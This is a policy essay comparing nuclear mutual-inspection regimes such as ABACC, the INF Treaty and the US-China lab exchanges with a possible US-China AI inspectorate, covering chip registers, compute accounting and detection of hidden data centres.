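Inspectors first visited the declared bases, depots, training sites and factories to check whether the missiles and launchers there matched each side's declaration, much as ABACC checks a plant's inventory. American teams made 114 of these first inspections and Soviet teams 31, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans made more because the Soviet Union had declared 133 sites and the United States only 31.

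Inspectors then watched the other side destroy its missiles, and returned to confirm that the sites had closed. Each government could also demand short-notice visits, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a maximum of 185 each. By June 1994 both had used all 105 visits allowed up to then, according to another Federation of American Scientists page. Governments that distrust each other evidently see some value in continuing to inspect even when they expect to find nothing.

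The most intrusive arrangement was at two factories. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors could live beside a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made the banned Pershing II missile, and up to 30 Americans could live beside the Soviet assembly plant at Votkinsk. They kept a round-the-clock watch on what left each factory. Votkinsk went on assembling long-range missiles that the treaty allowed, so the Americans there had to tell these from banned ones.

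Under the INF Treaty, the United States carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540, a total of 1,391 over thirteen years, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). That is about 107 a year, close to ABACC's rate. The totals depend on what is counted, since the 1994 figures already put the Soviet side at 554, more than the 2001 total.

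The treaty settled two issues that the Koreans could not. The first was that the two sides had different things to show. Washington and Moscow agreed to open every declared site rather than bargain over an equal exchange, and accepted that the Americans would see four times as many places as the Soviets. The second was bases in third countries. The treaty provided for inspections at American missile bases in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and at Soviet ones in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

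The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in power. Both also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither staked its survival on the INF Treaty. The missiles were easy to count because they were large and came from a few factories. Because the limit was zero, a single missile found after the deadline would have been a violation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that satellites helped the inspectors. The two Koreas had no such help.

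No outside agency oversaw the treaty, and the two governments had no joint inspectorate. They took disputes to a Special Verification Commission in Geneva, which met 26 times by the State Department's count and 23 by Disarmament Diplomacy's. Much of its work was practical. The two sides amended the memorandum on inspection procedures 16 times, so even with detailed treaty texts and experienced lawyers, they kept finding questions they hadn't foreseen.

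The inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, to praise from both governments, but the ban had no end date. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would withdraw, according to the reference page *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Washington had accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, and Russia had denied it. By then neither side had held an INF inspection for almost 18 years. Continued inspections might not have settled the dispute, because they covered only sites designated in the treaty. But the two governments had given up routine inspections of each other's missile sites long before they needed them, and ABACC's permanent status makes Brazil and Argentina less likely to make the same mistake.

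### American and Chinese weapons laboratories, 1994–1999

The United States and China have never inspected each other's nuclear weapons programmes, but scientists from those programmes have worked together. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, traces these contacts to a Chinese delegation's visit in 1978.

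The early visits let both sides see things they normally could not. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen and took home pieces of rock for analysis. Five Americans followed in 1990, including three who worked on foreign intelligence. What American visitors learned about the tunnels and their geology later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs, according to a 2026 history from the American Foreign Service Association. When Chinese weapons scientists asked in 1994 to see the American test site in Nevada in return, the US Department of Energy refused.

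That July the State Department authorised a formal programme between the three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Prindle (1998), a project manager at Sandia, one of the three, describes it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Government officials did not take part in the exchanges, but a committee from six American agencies supervised them. Each country paid its own costs. The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

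The largest project was a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998. Chinese and American scientists equipped a storeroom of nuclear material to show officials how to protect and account for it. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the radiation detectors, while the Americans supplied alarms, sensors and accounting software. The work was similar to what ABACC's engineers do, except that neither country was checking the other. There was no commitment for the scientists to verify, and the United States would learn how China might count its material but not how much it had.

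Another project failed because of secrecy. In 1996 the Americans proposed that the two countries jointly record the ground tremors from mining explosions, so that analysts could tell them apart from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's tests declined, fearing that the recordings would help others work out the power of its past bombs. Given what the United States had already done with the rocks from Lop Nur, the worry was reasonable, since a rival can learn something sensitive by combining harmless data with what it already has.

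Hecker had hoped for a broad scientific programme with China, like the one Los Alamos was running with Russia. American agencies limited it to nuclear security and arms control, partly because they feared espionage, and Hecker writes that the scientists lost much of the close contact they had built up. Scientists could deal directly with the weapons academy, but anyone who came as an official had to go through the military, and Hecker's first host in China had warned that there could be "no mixing" of the two.

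The exchanges ended in 1999. Four years earlier, an informant had given the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about American warheads, including the W-88, which arms submarine missiles. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen the designs. China denied any spying, the Arms Control Association reported. But the Congressional Research Service's *China* says that American intelligence agencies also concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this information had "probably accelerated" its weapons programme.

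None of this shows that the exchange programme leaked anything. Its joint projects began in 1997, two years after the informant appeared, so the leak cannot have come from them, although it could have come from earlier visits. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a reply to the committee, argues that strict controls were in place from the start and that the programme was just beginning to produce results. Hecker, who ran one of the accused laboratories and so is not a neutral source, writes that nobody has proved the charge of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. An official panel that examined the damage advised against abandoning scientific contacts. Congress ignored this advice, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the laboratories for several years.

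An attempt to restart the exchanges failed. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume them. But a Chinese general required a letter from the US government stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. American officials could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The letter mattered in China because many people there believed the Cox committee's accusation of theft, and scientists who had been national heroes now had friends and relatives who thought they had copied their bombs. The accusation had embarrassed both partners at home, and neither government would accept the political damage of clearing the other.

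Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes did recover. American laboratories helped secure radioactive material at 11 facilities near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and scientists who had trained in the United States built much of China's system for accounting for civilian nuclear material. The IAEA, which China joined in 1984, gave this civilian work a purpose that did not depend on relations with Washington, but the agency had no role in the weapons laboratories' programme.

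The partners were also very unequal. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and China 45 or 46, so critics could easily portray any exchange as a gift to the weaker side. Argentina and Brazil were close enough in ability that each expected to learn something from the other. Hecker thinks *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report on American research ties with China, is alarmingly similar to the Cox report. The AI talks Washington and Beijing set up in September 2026 could face the same accusation, whatever their experts disclose.

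### Proposals to copy ABACC elsewhere

Several people have proposed versions of ABACC for the Middle East. The Institute for Science and International Security's list of events, *Regional Safeguards*, includes an October 1997 workshop on the idea. Kutchesfahani (2014) suggested a regional inspection body for nuclear energy as an easier first step than a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which diplomats had failed to negotiate. More recently, Ahram Online's *A roadmap for a WMD-free Middle East* named ABACC as a model for checks between historical rivals.

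A participant in the 2001 Korean workshop, who had helped to run similar meetings in the Middle East, said that Israel's defence ministry and atomic energy commission had studied ABACC's treaties closely. Israeli officials would not rely on the IAEA's assurance that Iran had no bomb, and wanted their own people among the inspectors. But they wanted the Arab states to become democracies first, which the participant thought might take 50 years. Israel and the United States did not attend the United Nations conference on a weapons-free zone in November 2019, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Seizing opportunities and playing the long game* (2020).

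Dunlap argues that the main obstacle in the Middle East is that only one rival has nuclear weapons, and that Korea now has the same problem. A state with a secret arsenal would have to reveal it to inspectors, while its neighbours would reveal only that they had none. Inspectors could count the region's civilian nuclear material as easily as they do in Brazil. However, Israel would not accept a count that included its weapons material, and Iran would be unlikely to accept one that left it out.

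India and Pakistan are more evenly matched, since both have nuclear weapons. *Moving Toward a Regional Safeguards System in South Asia* (Killinger and Griggs, 2001) proposed technical cooperation and a regional inspection system for the two countries, based on the example of Argentina and Brazil. Dunlap also finds the idea somewhat more plausible there, but thinks the two governments lack the will to accept a strict schedule of inspections.

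Every January, India and Pakistan give each other a list of the coordinates of their nuclear sites, which the other side has promised not to attack. According to the Stanley Center, they have done this for more than three decades, even during crises. Neither sends inspectors to check whether the other's list is complete. They have little need to, because the agreement doesn't protect a site left off the list. This kind of exchange can survive very bad relations because it requires so little and gives each side a reason to declare its sites honestly.

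An agency like ABACC for India and Pakistan would have to leave out their weapons programmes, which are the main reason each country worries about the other. The United States and China would face a similar limit if they inspected each other's civilian AI work and exempted their armed forces.

| Case | Balance of power | What inspectors could count | Outside agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
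| Argentina and Brazil, since 1991 | Roughly equal | All nuclear material | IAEA, by joint treaty | Inspections continue |
| North and South Korea, 1992–1993 | Unequal, with American forces in the South | Nuclear material, but the dispute was over military bases | IAEA, under separate agreements | No inspections |
| United States and Soviet Union, INF Treaty | Roughly equal | Missiles, launchers and declared sites | None | 1,391 inspections, 1988–2001; US withdrawal in 2019 |
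| American and Chinese weapons laboratories, 1994–1999 | United States far ahead | Nothing, as there was no commitment to check | None | Ended after espionage charges |
| Middle East (proposed) | Only Israel has nuclear weapons | Civilian nuclear material | IAEA, which Israel distrusts | Never created |
| India and Pakistan (proposed) | Both have nuclear weapons | Civilian nuclear material | IAEA, at some civilian plants | Yearly exchange of site lists only |

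## Could a two-country inspectorate stand without a universal agency?

ABACC worked without the IAEA as a full partner for only about two years, from its first inspections in 1992 until the Quadripartite Agreement took effect on 4 March 1994. Those years show that a two-country inspectorate can start work before a universal agency takes part. They are weak evidence that it could last without one, because Argentina and Brazil had already signed the agreement that would bring the IAEA in.

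### Two years nearly alone

The IAEA was inspecting some plants in both countries long before 1991, because foreign suppliers of reactors and fuel usually insisted that it inspect what they had sold, such as the German-built power station Atucha I. The plants Argentina and Brazil built themselves were outside this system. They included the plants that would have been most useful for making a bomb, such as the enrichment plants at Pilcaniyeu and Aramar.

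The IAEA's plant agreements stayed in force during the two-year interval, so ABACC worked alongside the IAEA at the imported plants and was the only inspectorate with a right to enter the other plants. The Quadripartite Agreement, whose text is in the Centre for International Law's *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), later suspended the plant agreements. If a supplier country was a party to one of them, the IAEA had to consult that country before the suspension, and the promise not to use its goods for military purposes still applied.

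The IAEA's Board approved the Quadripartite Agreement on 7 December 1991. According to NTI, the Bilateral Agreement took effect only that month. Anyone in either government who considered hiding uranium from ABACC in 1992 knew that the IAEA would soon ask for a complete inventory. That expectation may partly explain the good behaviour of those two years.

ABACC had to send the IAEA a first report on all nuclear material in both countries by the end of April 1994, less than two months after the agreement took effect. It could hardly have met that deadline if it had started work only in March. An American and Chinese AI inspectorate could similarly help start a universal agency by handing over its records and some inspectors who had already tried out the procedures.

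The IAEA's inspections also depend on the two-country treaty, because the Quadripartite Agreement, as originally worded, lasts only as long as Argentina and Brazil are parties to the Bilateral Agreement. If that treaty collapsed, both countries would still be NPT members and owe the IAEA a safeguards agreement. The IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 Between the Republic of Argentina* lists exchanges of letters, published between 1997 and 2000, that connect the existing arrangement with the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

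### How the two agencies divide the work

Under the Quadripartite Agreement, the IAEA checks ABACC's findings and takes some of its own measurements, but does not repeat all of ABACC's work.

| Task | ABACC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Plant records and reports | Collects them, checks them and sends the IAEA monthly reports | Keeps its own inventory for each country |
| Plant designs | Collects and examines them | Examines them separately and visits with ABACC |
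| Inspections | Inspects under the Common System and sends its reports to the IAEA | Makes its own inspections, up to a ceiling for each plant |
| Samples | Takes them with the IAEA, from the same randomly chosen items | Takes them with ABACC and can request extra ones |
| Conclusion | Reaches its own | Reaches its own |

The ceilings restrict how much the IAEA can inspect. The agreement measures material in "effective kilograms", which for uranium enriched to 1% or more means its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. The imaginary fuel plant described earlier, with about 1,000 kilograms of uranium at 4%, holds 1.6 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.04²). That is below the agreement's threshold of five, so the IAEA could make only one routine inspection there a year.

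A commercial plant that processed 100 tonnes a year at the same enrichment would handle 160 effective kilograms, so the IAEA could spend up to 164 inspector-days there (100 + 0.4 × 160). The ceiling is 50 days at a power reactor and at least 450 at a plant handling plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%.

Within these ceilings, the IAEA takes ABACC's work into account when it decides how much to inspect, and it needs to do less when ABACC does its job well. ABACC naturally likes this arrangement. Sonia Fernández Moreno told a safeguards conference in Texas in August 2026 that regional systems make international inspection more effective (ABACC, 2026).

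Argentina and Brazil also have some control over IAEA inspections. They can reject individual IAEA inspectors, although repeated refusals go to the IAEA's Board, and ABACC's inspectors can accompany the IAEA's. On routine inspections, the IAEA can enter only agreed points in each plant. To go further, it can request a special inspection, but it has to consult ABACC and the government first. If they refuse, it has to take the matter to its Board or to arbitration.

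Coordination has sometimes been slack. The agreement set up a Liaison Committee of the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA, which was supposed to meet at least once a year, but NTI dates its ninth meeting to June 2003 and its tenth to December 2008. A technical subcommittee met in between, so the inspectors stayed in contact, but the senior officials evidently felt little urgency.

### When partners look the other way

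Partners who inspect each other have a reason to be lenient. Even if the governments don't conspire, officials may accept a poor explanation to protect the good relationship that makes mutual inspection possible. Argentina did something like this in 1986, when its specialists doubted Brazil's account of the Cachimbo shafts but its foreign ministry did not press the matter.

A third party reduces this risk only if it gathers some of its own evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a partner's inspectors notice 80% of breaches but their government reports only half of those. Then 60% of breaches stay hidden. If IAEA inspectors independently catch half of all breaches, the hidden share falls to 30% (0.6 × 0.5). If the IAEA just accepted ABACC's findings, the share would stay at 60%.

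That is why the Quadripartite Agreement requires the IAEA to make independent measurements, and why each agency must reach its own conclusion. The IAEA must also consider how far the plants' operators are independent of ABACC's safeguards. The two are not completely separate, since ABACC's inspectors come from the two countries' nuclear industries. In December 2025, according to ABACC (2025), six ABACC and six IAEA inspectors took a course on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants. The Brazilian navy's technology centre and the company that runs the Resende enrichment plant helped to organise it. Inspectors need to learn how a plant works from the people who run it, but those people have an interest in what the inspectors look at.

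Other countries need assurance too. Argentina might be satisfied that a secret Brazilian programme did not threaten it, but Chile or the United States would still want to know about the programme. The two neighbours could even agree to exempt an activity from their rules. In the 1960s both wanted to keep the right to conduct "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and a joint inspectorate founded then might have allowed them.

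MercoPress' *Argentina and Brazil commemorate when they agreed to make Latin America* (2021) quotes ABACC's mission as giving a guarantee to Argentina, Brazil "and the international community". ABACC can give that guarantee to Argentina and Brazil on its own, because each government has its own people among the inspectors. A government in Europe or Asia has none, so it has more reason to believe the IAEA than ABACC.

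### Is inspecting declared plants twice enough?

Critics of the arrangement focus on the Additional Protocol, which Argentina and Brazil have long declined to adopt. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists Brazil as still without one. The protocol would widen inspectors' access and require both countries to report on some work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts.

The delegation of Brazil (2026) told the NPT's review conference in May that the treaty requires only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which Brazil has, and that the Additional Protocol is voluntary. It also argued that two sets of inspections already give credible assurance because they reinforce each other. The delegation of Argentina presented ABACC to the same conference as an international example of verification between countries.

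Fairness matters as much to Brazil as the law does. Its delegation complained that the nuclear-weapon states were relying more on their arsenals while asking others for more guarantees. In a paper on the Brazilian Senate's website, Brazilian officials argued that every country should accept comprehensive safeguards before anyone asks those that already have them to accept new obligations. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge technology, and this led to a dispute with the IAEA over access to Resende.

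Brazil's delegation told the conference that the IAEA has consistently found no diversion of "declared nuclear material". The critics object that this leaves out anything Brazil has not declared. A country must have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol before the IAEA will conclude that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. ABACC's *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors* (2026) itself describes the protocol as a way for the IAEA to conclude that a country has no undeclared material or activities.

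A second inspector at a declared plant does little to help find a secret one. Talk between colleagues is useful, but it can't replace a right to visit. Pilcaniyeu was a secret even from Ornstein, who worked at Argentina's own atomic energy commission. This weakens a possible defense of ABACC, that people in the two small nuclear industries know each other so well that an Argentine engineer would probably hear about a hidden Brazilian plant.

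Critics are right that ABACC and the IAEA cannot rule out undeclared nuclear activity without the Additional Protocol, though Brazil is right that the NPT does not require it. Nobody has produced evidence of a secret weapons programme in either country since ABACC began, so the practical risk is probably small. A bigger worry is that two less trusted neighbours could follow their example, setting up an agency of their own and citing it as a reason to decline the protocol.

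In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that export nuclear technology, tightened its rules on selling equipment for enrichment and for extracting plutonium. The new rule accepts a regional arrangement like ABACC's while a buyer has yet to bring the Additional Protocol into force, and sets no deadline for doing so. NTI reports that the group recognised the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative to the protocol, which overstates the concession.

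Argentina and Brazil both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so it could not have adopted a rule that shut them out without their consent. Its decision is therefore better evidence of their bargaining power than of ABACC's ability to find secret plants.

### Brazil's nuclear submarine

Brazil's navy is designing a submarine with a nuclear reactor and conventional weapons. The NPT allows this, but it is awkward for inspectors, who normally need to be able to locate and check the fuel. A nuclear submarine can stay at sea for a long time, as WorldECR's *Brazil kicks off talks with IAEA on fuel for planned nuclear submarine* (2022) points out, and navies do not want foreigners examining their reactors.

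Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement lets Brazil use safeguarded material in a submarine under "special procedures" that replace the ordinary ones while the fuel is in use. Brazil must promise not to use the material in weapons and must keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. The arrangement may cover timing, procedures and reporting, but it can't require Brazil to reveal classified information about the submarine or to ask permission to build it.

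Brazil says it will use low enriched uranium, which is less attractive to a bomb-maker than the highly enriched fuel in American submarines, but the quantity could still matter. For example, a tonne of uranium enriched to 7.5% contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity.

The talks have been slow. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate and sent a proposal in May 2022. The IAEA visited the relevant facilities that autumn and offered its own ideas. Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA held four more meetings between May 2023 and November 2024. In September 2024 they tested a way to check the design of the land-based prototype reactor without exposing sensitive parts.

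In May 2026 Brazil reported regular consultations and visits by senior officials of both agencies, but gave no date for finishing. There is time, because the submarine has been delayed. In 2009, according to NTI, Brazil expected to have it operational by 2021. Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* that it is now due in 2038 and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year.

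ABACC takes part in these talks, but under Article 13 the arrangement is between Brazil and the IAEA. If ABACC were the only inspectorate, Argentina would have to decide whether the Brazilian navy's secrecy was acceptable and weigh this against everything else it wanted from Brazil. Under the present system, the IAEA's Director General will send the finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action". It isn't clear whether the Board could reject it.

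In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's mission to the United Nations in Vienna supports sending the arrangement to the Board but opposes any parallel process outside the IAEA's secretariat. Australia has its own interest, because it plans to acquire nuclear submarines with American and British help. China has called for a process open to all IAEA members to deal with the Australian case, so it would find it hard to argue later that only Washington and Beijing should decide which military AI systems to exempt from inspection.

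The IAEA also has sources of information that ABACC lacks. In 2024, after press reports that France would keep helping Brazil with the submarine, the IAEA asked France for any relevant information. France has an Additional Protocol, so it has to report certain nuclear exports and cooperation. It replied that its help, which began in 2008, concerned the submarine's conventional parts. ABACC has no treaty with France that would let it demand such an answer.

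### Who could play the IAEA's part for AI

No organisation could do everything for American and Chinese AI inspectors that the IAEA does for ABACC. The national AI institutes come closest in technical skill. Members of their international network have tested the same models and compared results, much as nuclear laboratories do with identical samples.

The United States is a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes and China is not a member, so Beijing would have no reason to accept the network's verdicts. The institutes also depend largely on developers' willingness to let them in. Individual institutes from third countries might work better, such as Singapore's, because Singapore has good relations with both powers. Washington and Beijing could each have the right to reject particular inspectors, as Argentina and Brazil can with the IAEA's.

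The United Nations has the broadest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member expert scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel is meant to summarise research and has no inspectors or laboratories. It could still review a two-country inspectorate's methods and publish an opinion on whether they were sound, without access to any company's models. The main obstacle would be Washington's opposition to global AI regulation.

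China's candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025 and which would probably have its headquarters there. Beijing has presented it mainly as a way to coordinate policy and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. Even if it hired technical staff, Americans would not trust an organisation founded and hosted by China to judge China neutrally. Chinese officials would have the same objection to a coalition led by the United States.

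Some of the work could go to bodies that already include both countries. American and Chinese experts sit on the international committee that writes AI standards for the standards organisations ISO and IEC. That committee could define terms and test procedures, as the IAEA defined nuclear material before ABACC existed. It works slowly, though, and has no power to check whether anyone follows its standards.

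A third party might also help without entering a laboratory. After each inspection, the two sides could give it a digital fingerprint of their report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but neither side could later rewrite its findings undetected. The third party could also test open-weight models that the joint inspectors had already examined. If its results differed greatly from theirs, other governments would know to treat the inspectors' findings on secret models with caution. This check could expose incompetence, but would be much less likely to expose a deal over models that no outsider could test.

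### What a two-country body would lack meanwhile

Washington and Beijing are less likely than Argentina and Brazil to cover up each other's breaches. Inspections under the INF Treaty ran for thirteen years without a third party, and the United States and the Soviet Union had little reason to do each other favours. An American inspector who found a Chinese violation would probably be eager to report it.

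The two powers could collude more easily when writing the rules. Both might want to exempt their armed forces, for example, or set limits that mainly constrain countries trying to catch up. ABACC lacked this freedom because the Quadripartite Agreement takes its definition of a significant quantity from the IAEA. Even if inspectors applied a self-serving AI agreement honestly, other governments would still have reason to object.

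A US-China inspectorate would also have no right to information from other countries. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan using Dutch machines. Inspectors checking whether a Chinese company had declared all its chips would want to know what its suppliers had shipped, as the IAEA wanted to know what France was giving Brazil. They could ask Washington to press its allies for this information, but Beijing would not trust figures obtained that way.

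Some of a universal agency's functions are easy to replace. The Quadripartite Agreement sends many disputes to five arbitrators. The IAEA chooses two; Argentina, Brazil and ABACC together choose two more; and those four choose the chairman. If they can't agree, the president of the International Court of Justice can be asked to appoint one. An AI treaty could copy this with two American and two Chinese arbitrators, provided both governments accepted someone to name the fifth if those four couldn't agree.

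A US-China AI inspectorate would lose little by lacking the IAEA's power to refer a country to the UN Security Council, since both governments can veto the Council's decisions. At most, a finding against one government would give the other a reason to end the agreement and evidence to show its allies. Those allies would be more likely to believe the evidence if someone other than the accuser had checked it.

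If Brazil withdrew from ABACC, the NPT would still require it to accept IAEA inspection, but no other treaty would require China or the United States to keep admitting inspectors after withdrawing from a two-country AI agreement.

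## What AI inspectors could count and test

ABACC's inspectors count and measure uranium. The nearest equivalent for an American and Chinese inspectorate would be the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Inspectors could count chips more exactly than anyone can weigh uranium. It is harder to find out what the chips have been computing, and harder still to determine what the resulting models can do.

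### Chips in place of uranium

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge countries' nuclear programmes (Krawec, 2026). For example, a data centre's operator could list its chips, memory, storage, and networking and cooling equipment, as a nuclear plant lists its material. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve soon because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. This is less of a problem for a two-country inspectorate than for a worldwide one, because each government could demand the lists from companies on its own territory.

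Here is how the main steps of ABACC's inspections could carry over to AI.

| ABACC's step | AI counterpart | Weakness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Declared plant | Declared data centre | A developer can split one training run between several sites |
| Design information | Training plan filed in advance, with the chips, duration, code and data | Developers change their plans mid-run, and a plan reveals more than a drawing of a building |
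| Stock of uranium | Number of chips | None: chips come in whole numbers |
| Movements of uranium | Chip-hours spent on each task | Nothing remains to weigh afterwards |
| Random samples | Re-running random pieces of recorded work | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras, seals on servers, devices that record network traffic | The recording devices are still prototypes |
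| Dust swipes | Satellite images, electricity use | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |

Counting chips would be the easy part. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and gives inspectors their serial numbers, but the operator has secretly moved 5,000 of them elsewhere. If the inspectors pick 100 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, there is only a 0.6% chance that all 100 are there. The check is effective because anyone training a large model in secret needs thousands of chips, whereas the uranium thief in the earlier example had to empty only ten containers.

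A count of chips shows only how much computing a site could do. Someone who diverts uranium has to remove it from the plant or process it there, and either changes the stock that inspectors measure. But a developer can misuse a chip in place without visibly changing it, so inspectors also need a record of what the chips did.

### A year's account for one site

The second account starts from a simple formula, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives as part of a proposal for auditing cloud companies:

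operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds in use

Cloud companies would calculate this for each customer and report it twice a year to the US export control bureau, with billing and usage records as evidence. A false report would have to match the invoices to escape detection.

Suppose that the site's 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but average 40% of that speed over a year, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the total is:

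100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 12.61 × 10²⁶ operations

The operator declares 9 × 10²⁶ operations for answering customers' requests, 2.5 × 10²⁶ for training one model and 0.86 × 10²⁶ for experiments. Inspectors subtract these from the total, much as ABACC compares a plant's books with its stock:

(12.61 − 9 − 2.5 − 0.86) × 10²⁶ = 0.25 × 10²⁶ = 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained

The gap is 2% of the year's use, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, which this site performs in less than three days at its usual pace.

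The gap might have an innocent cause, such as jobs that crashed and had to start again. It might also be a measurement error, because inspectors can't measure the total directly and would probably estimate it from the site's electricity use. Lucid Computing, a start-up testing this method, is aiming for an error of no more than 10% (*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*). If the typical error at the imaginary site were 10%, inspectors who wanted no more than one false alarm in twenty would have to ignore any gap below about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is twenty times the EU threshold.

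Daily readings would help if each day's error were independent, because the error on the year's total would fall to about 0.5%. They would not reduce a constant error, such as a wrong figure for how much computing a chip does per unit of electricity. An operator could also exploit uncertainty about how heavily the chips are used. Raising the average from 40% of top speed to 41% would add 3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for three training runs at the EU threshold.

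Inspectors would have to look at the work itself, as they must at a plant that handles a lot of plutonium, because an annual balance would not be enough.

### Why limits on compute go out of date

The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mainly on the physics of the nucleus, and better engineering changes it only a little. Experts disagree over whether inspectors should worry about 8 kilograms or 4, but a figure from decades ago is still useful.

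A limit on training compute has no such fixed basis, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a developer who needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 3 × 10²³ after five years, and a fixed limit of 10²⁵ would no longer keep developers from reaching that ability. Cheaper chips would also let many ordinary companies exceed the limit with harmless models, so inspectors would spend their time at the wrong sites.

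Anyone who obtains the weights of a finished model can skip most of the training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the size of a training run as a rough measure of danger, but they expect this measure to become inadequate, partly because much of the danger will come from further training of existing models and from how people use them.

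*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits on compute probably cannot indefinitely prevent a particular ability from spreading. It proposes using inspections to monitor the most advanced models, which would give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up. On this view, inspectors would have to revise the limit regularly. Four published proposals for a ceiling on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, according to the survey *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A two-country inspectorate would therefore need a way to change its limit without negotiating a new treaty, just as the INF Treaty's commission could change inspection procedures.

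### Registers and hidden sites

Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a register of AI chips, with the owner and location of each, in less than a year. Setting up inspections to count the chips would take about as long. Chips that reveal their location by answering timed signals from servers around the world would take two to four years. The main difficulty is protecting a secret key inside each chip, since anyone who extracted it could make another chip answer in its place.

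The register would start with gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest could probably be traced with more work, but they estimate that roughly a million chips could stay unaccounted for. A million chips like those at the imaginary site, running together at 40% of top speed, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours. New chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, as Scher and Thiergart point out.

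Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres. In the 1980s a Brazilian diplomat judged Argentina's secret enrichment plant by its electricity supply, and the same approach works for large AI sites. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The cooling at a 1,000-chip site looks like a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

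This evidence comes from a single program and a small sample. Intelligence agencies may do better than it suggests, but so could a government that was deliberately hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Even a small site matters given enough time. At 40% of top speed, 1,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. If developers halved the compute they needed every year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 36 days three years later.

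Uranium enrichment leaves dust that can give away an undeclared plant years later, but computing leaves nothing comparable.

### Checking what the chips did

The most direct way to check a declared task is to repeat part of it. The operator keeps records of the code, the data and the intermediate results, and inspectors re-run randomly chosen pieces to see whether they get the same answers. If 2% of the recorded pieces were false, inspectors who re-ran 150 of them would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

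The operator has to commit to the records before learning which pieces the inspectors will choose. ABACC's short-notice inspections rely on the same principle. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design, in which devices on the network cables capture the evidence and inspectors re-run samples on computers with no outside connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes such a device, which would record everything entering or leaving a group of chips for later checking. Both sides would have to trust the device and the computers used for re-running, and nobody has yet built a facility that American and Chinese officials both trust.

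Re-running can show that the records are correct but not that they are complete. Baker and colleagues, building on an IAEA framework, therefore want a separate check for any large undeclared use, at known or hidden sites. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so inspectors gain little by perfecting one and neglecting the others.

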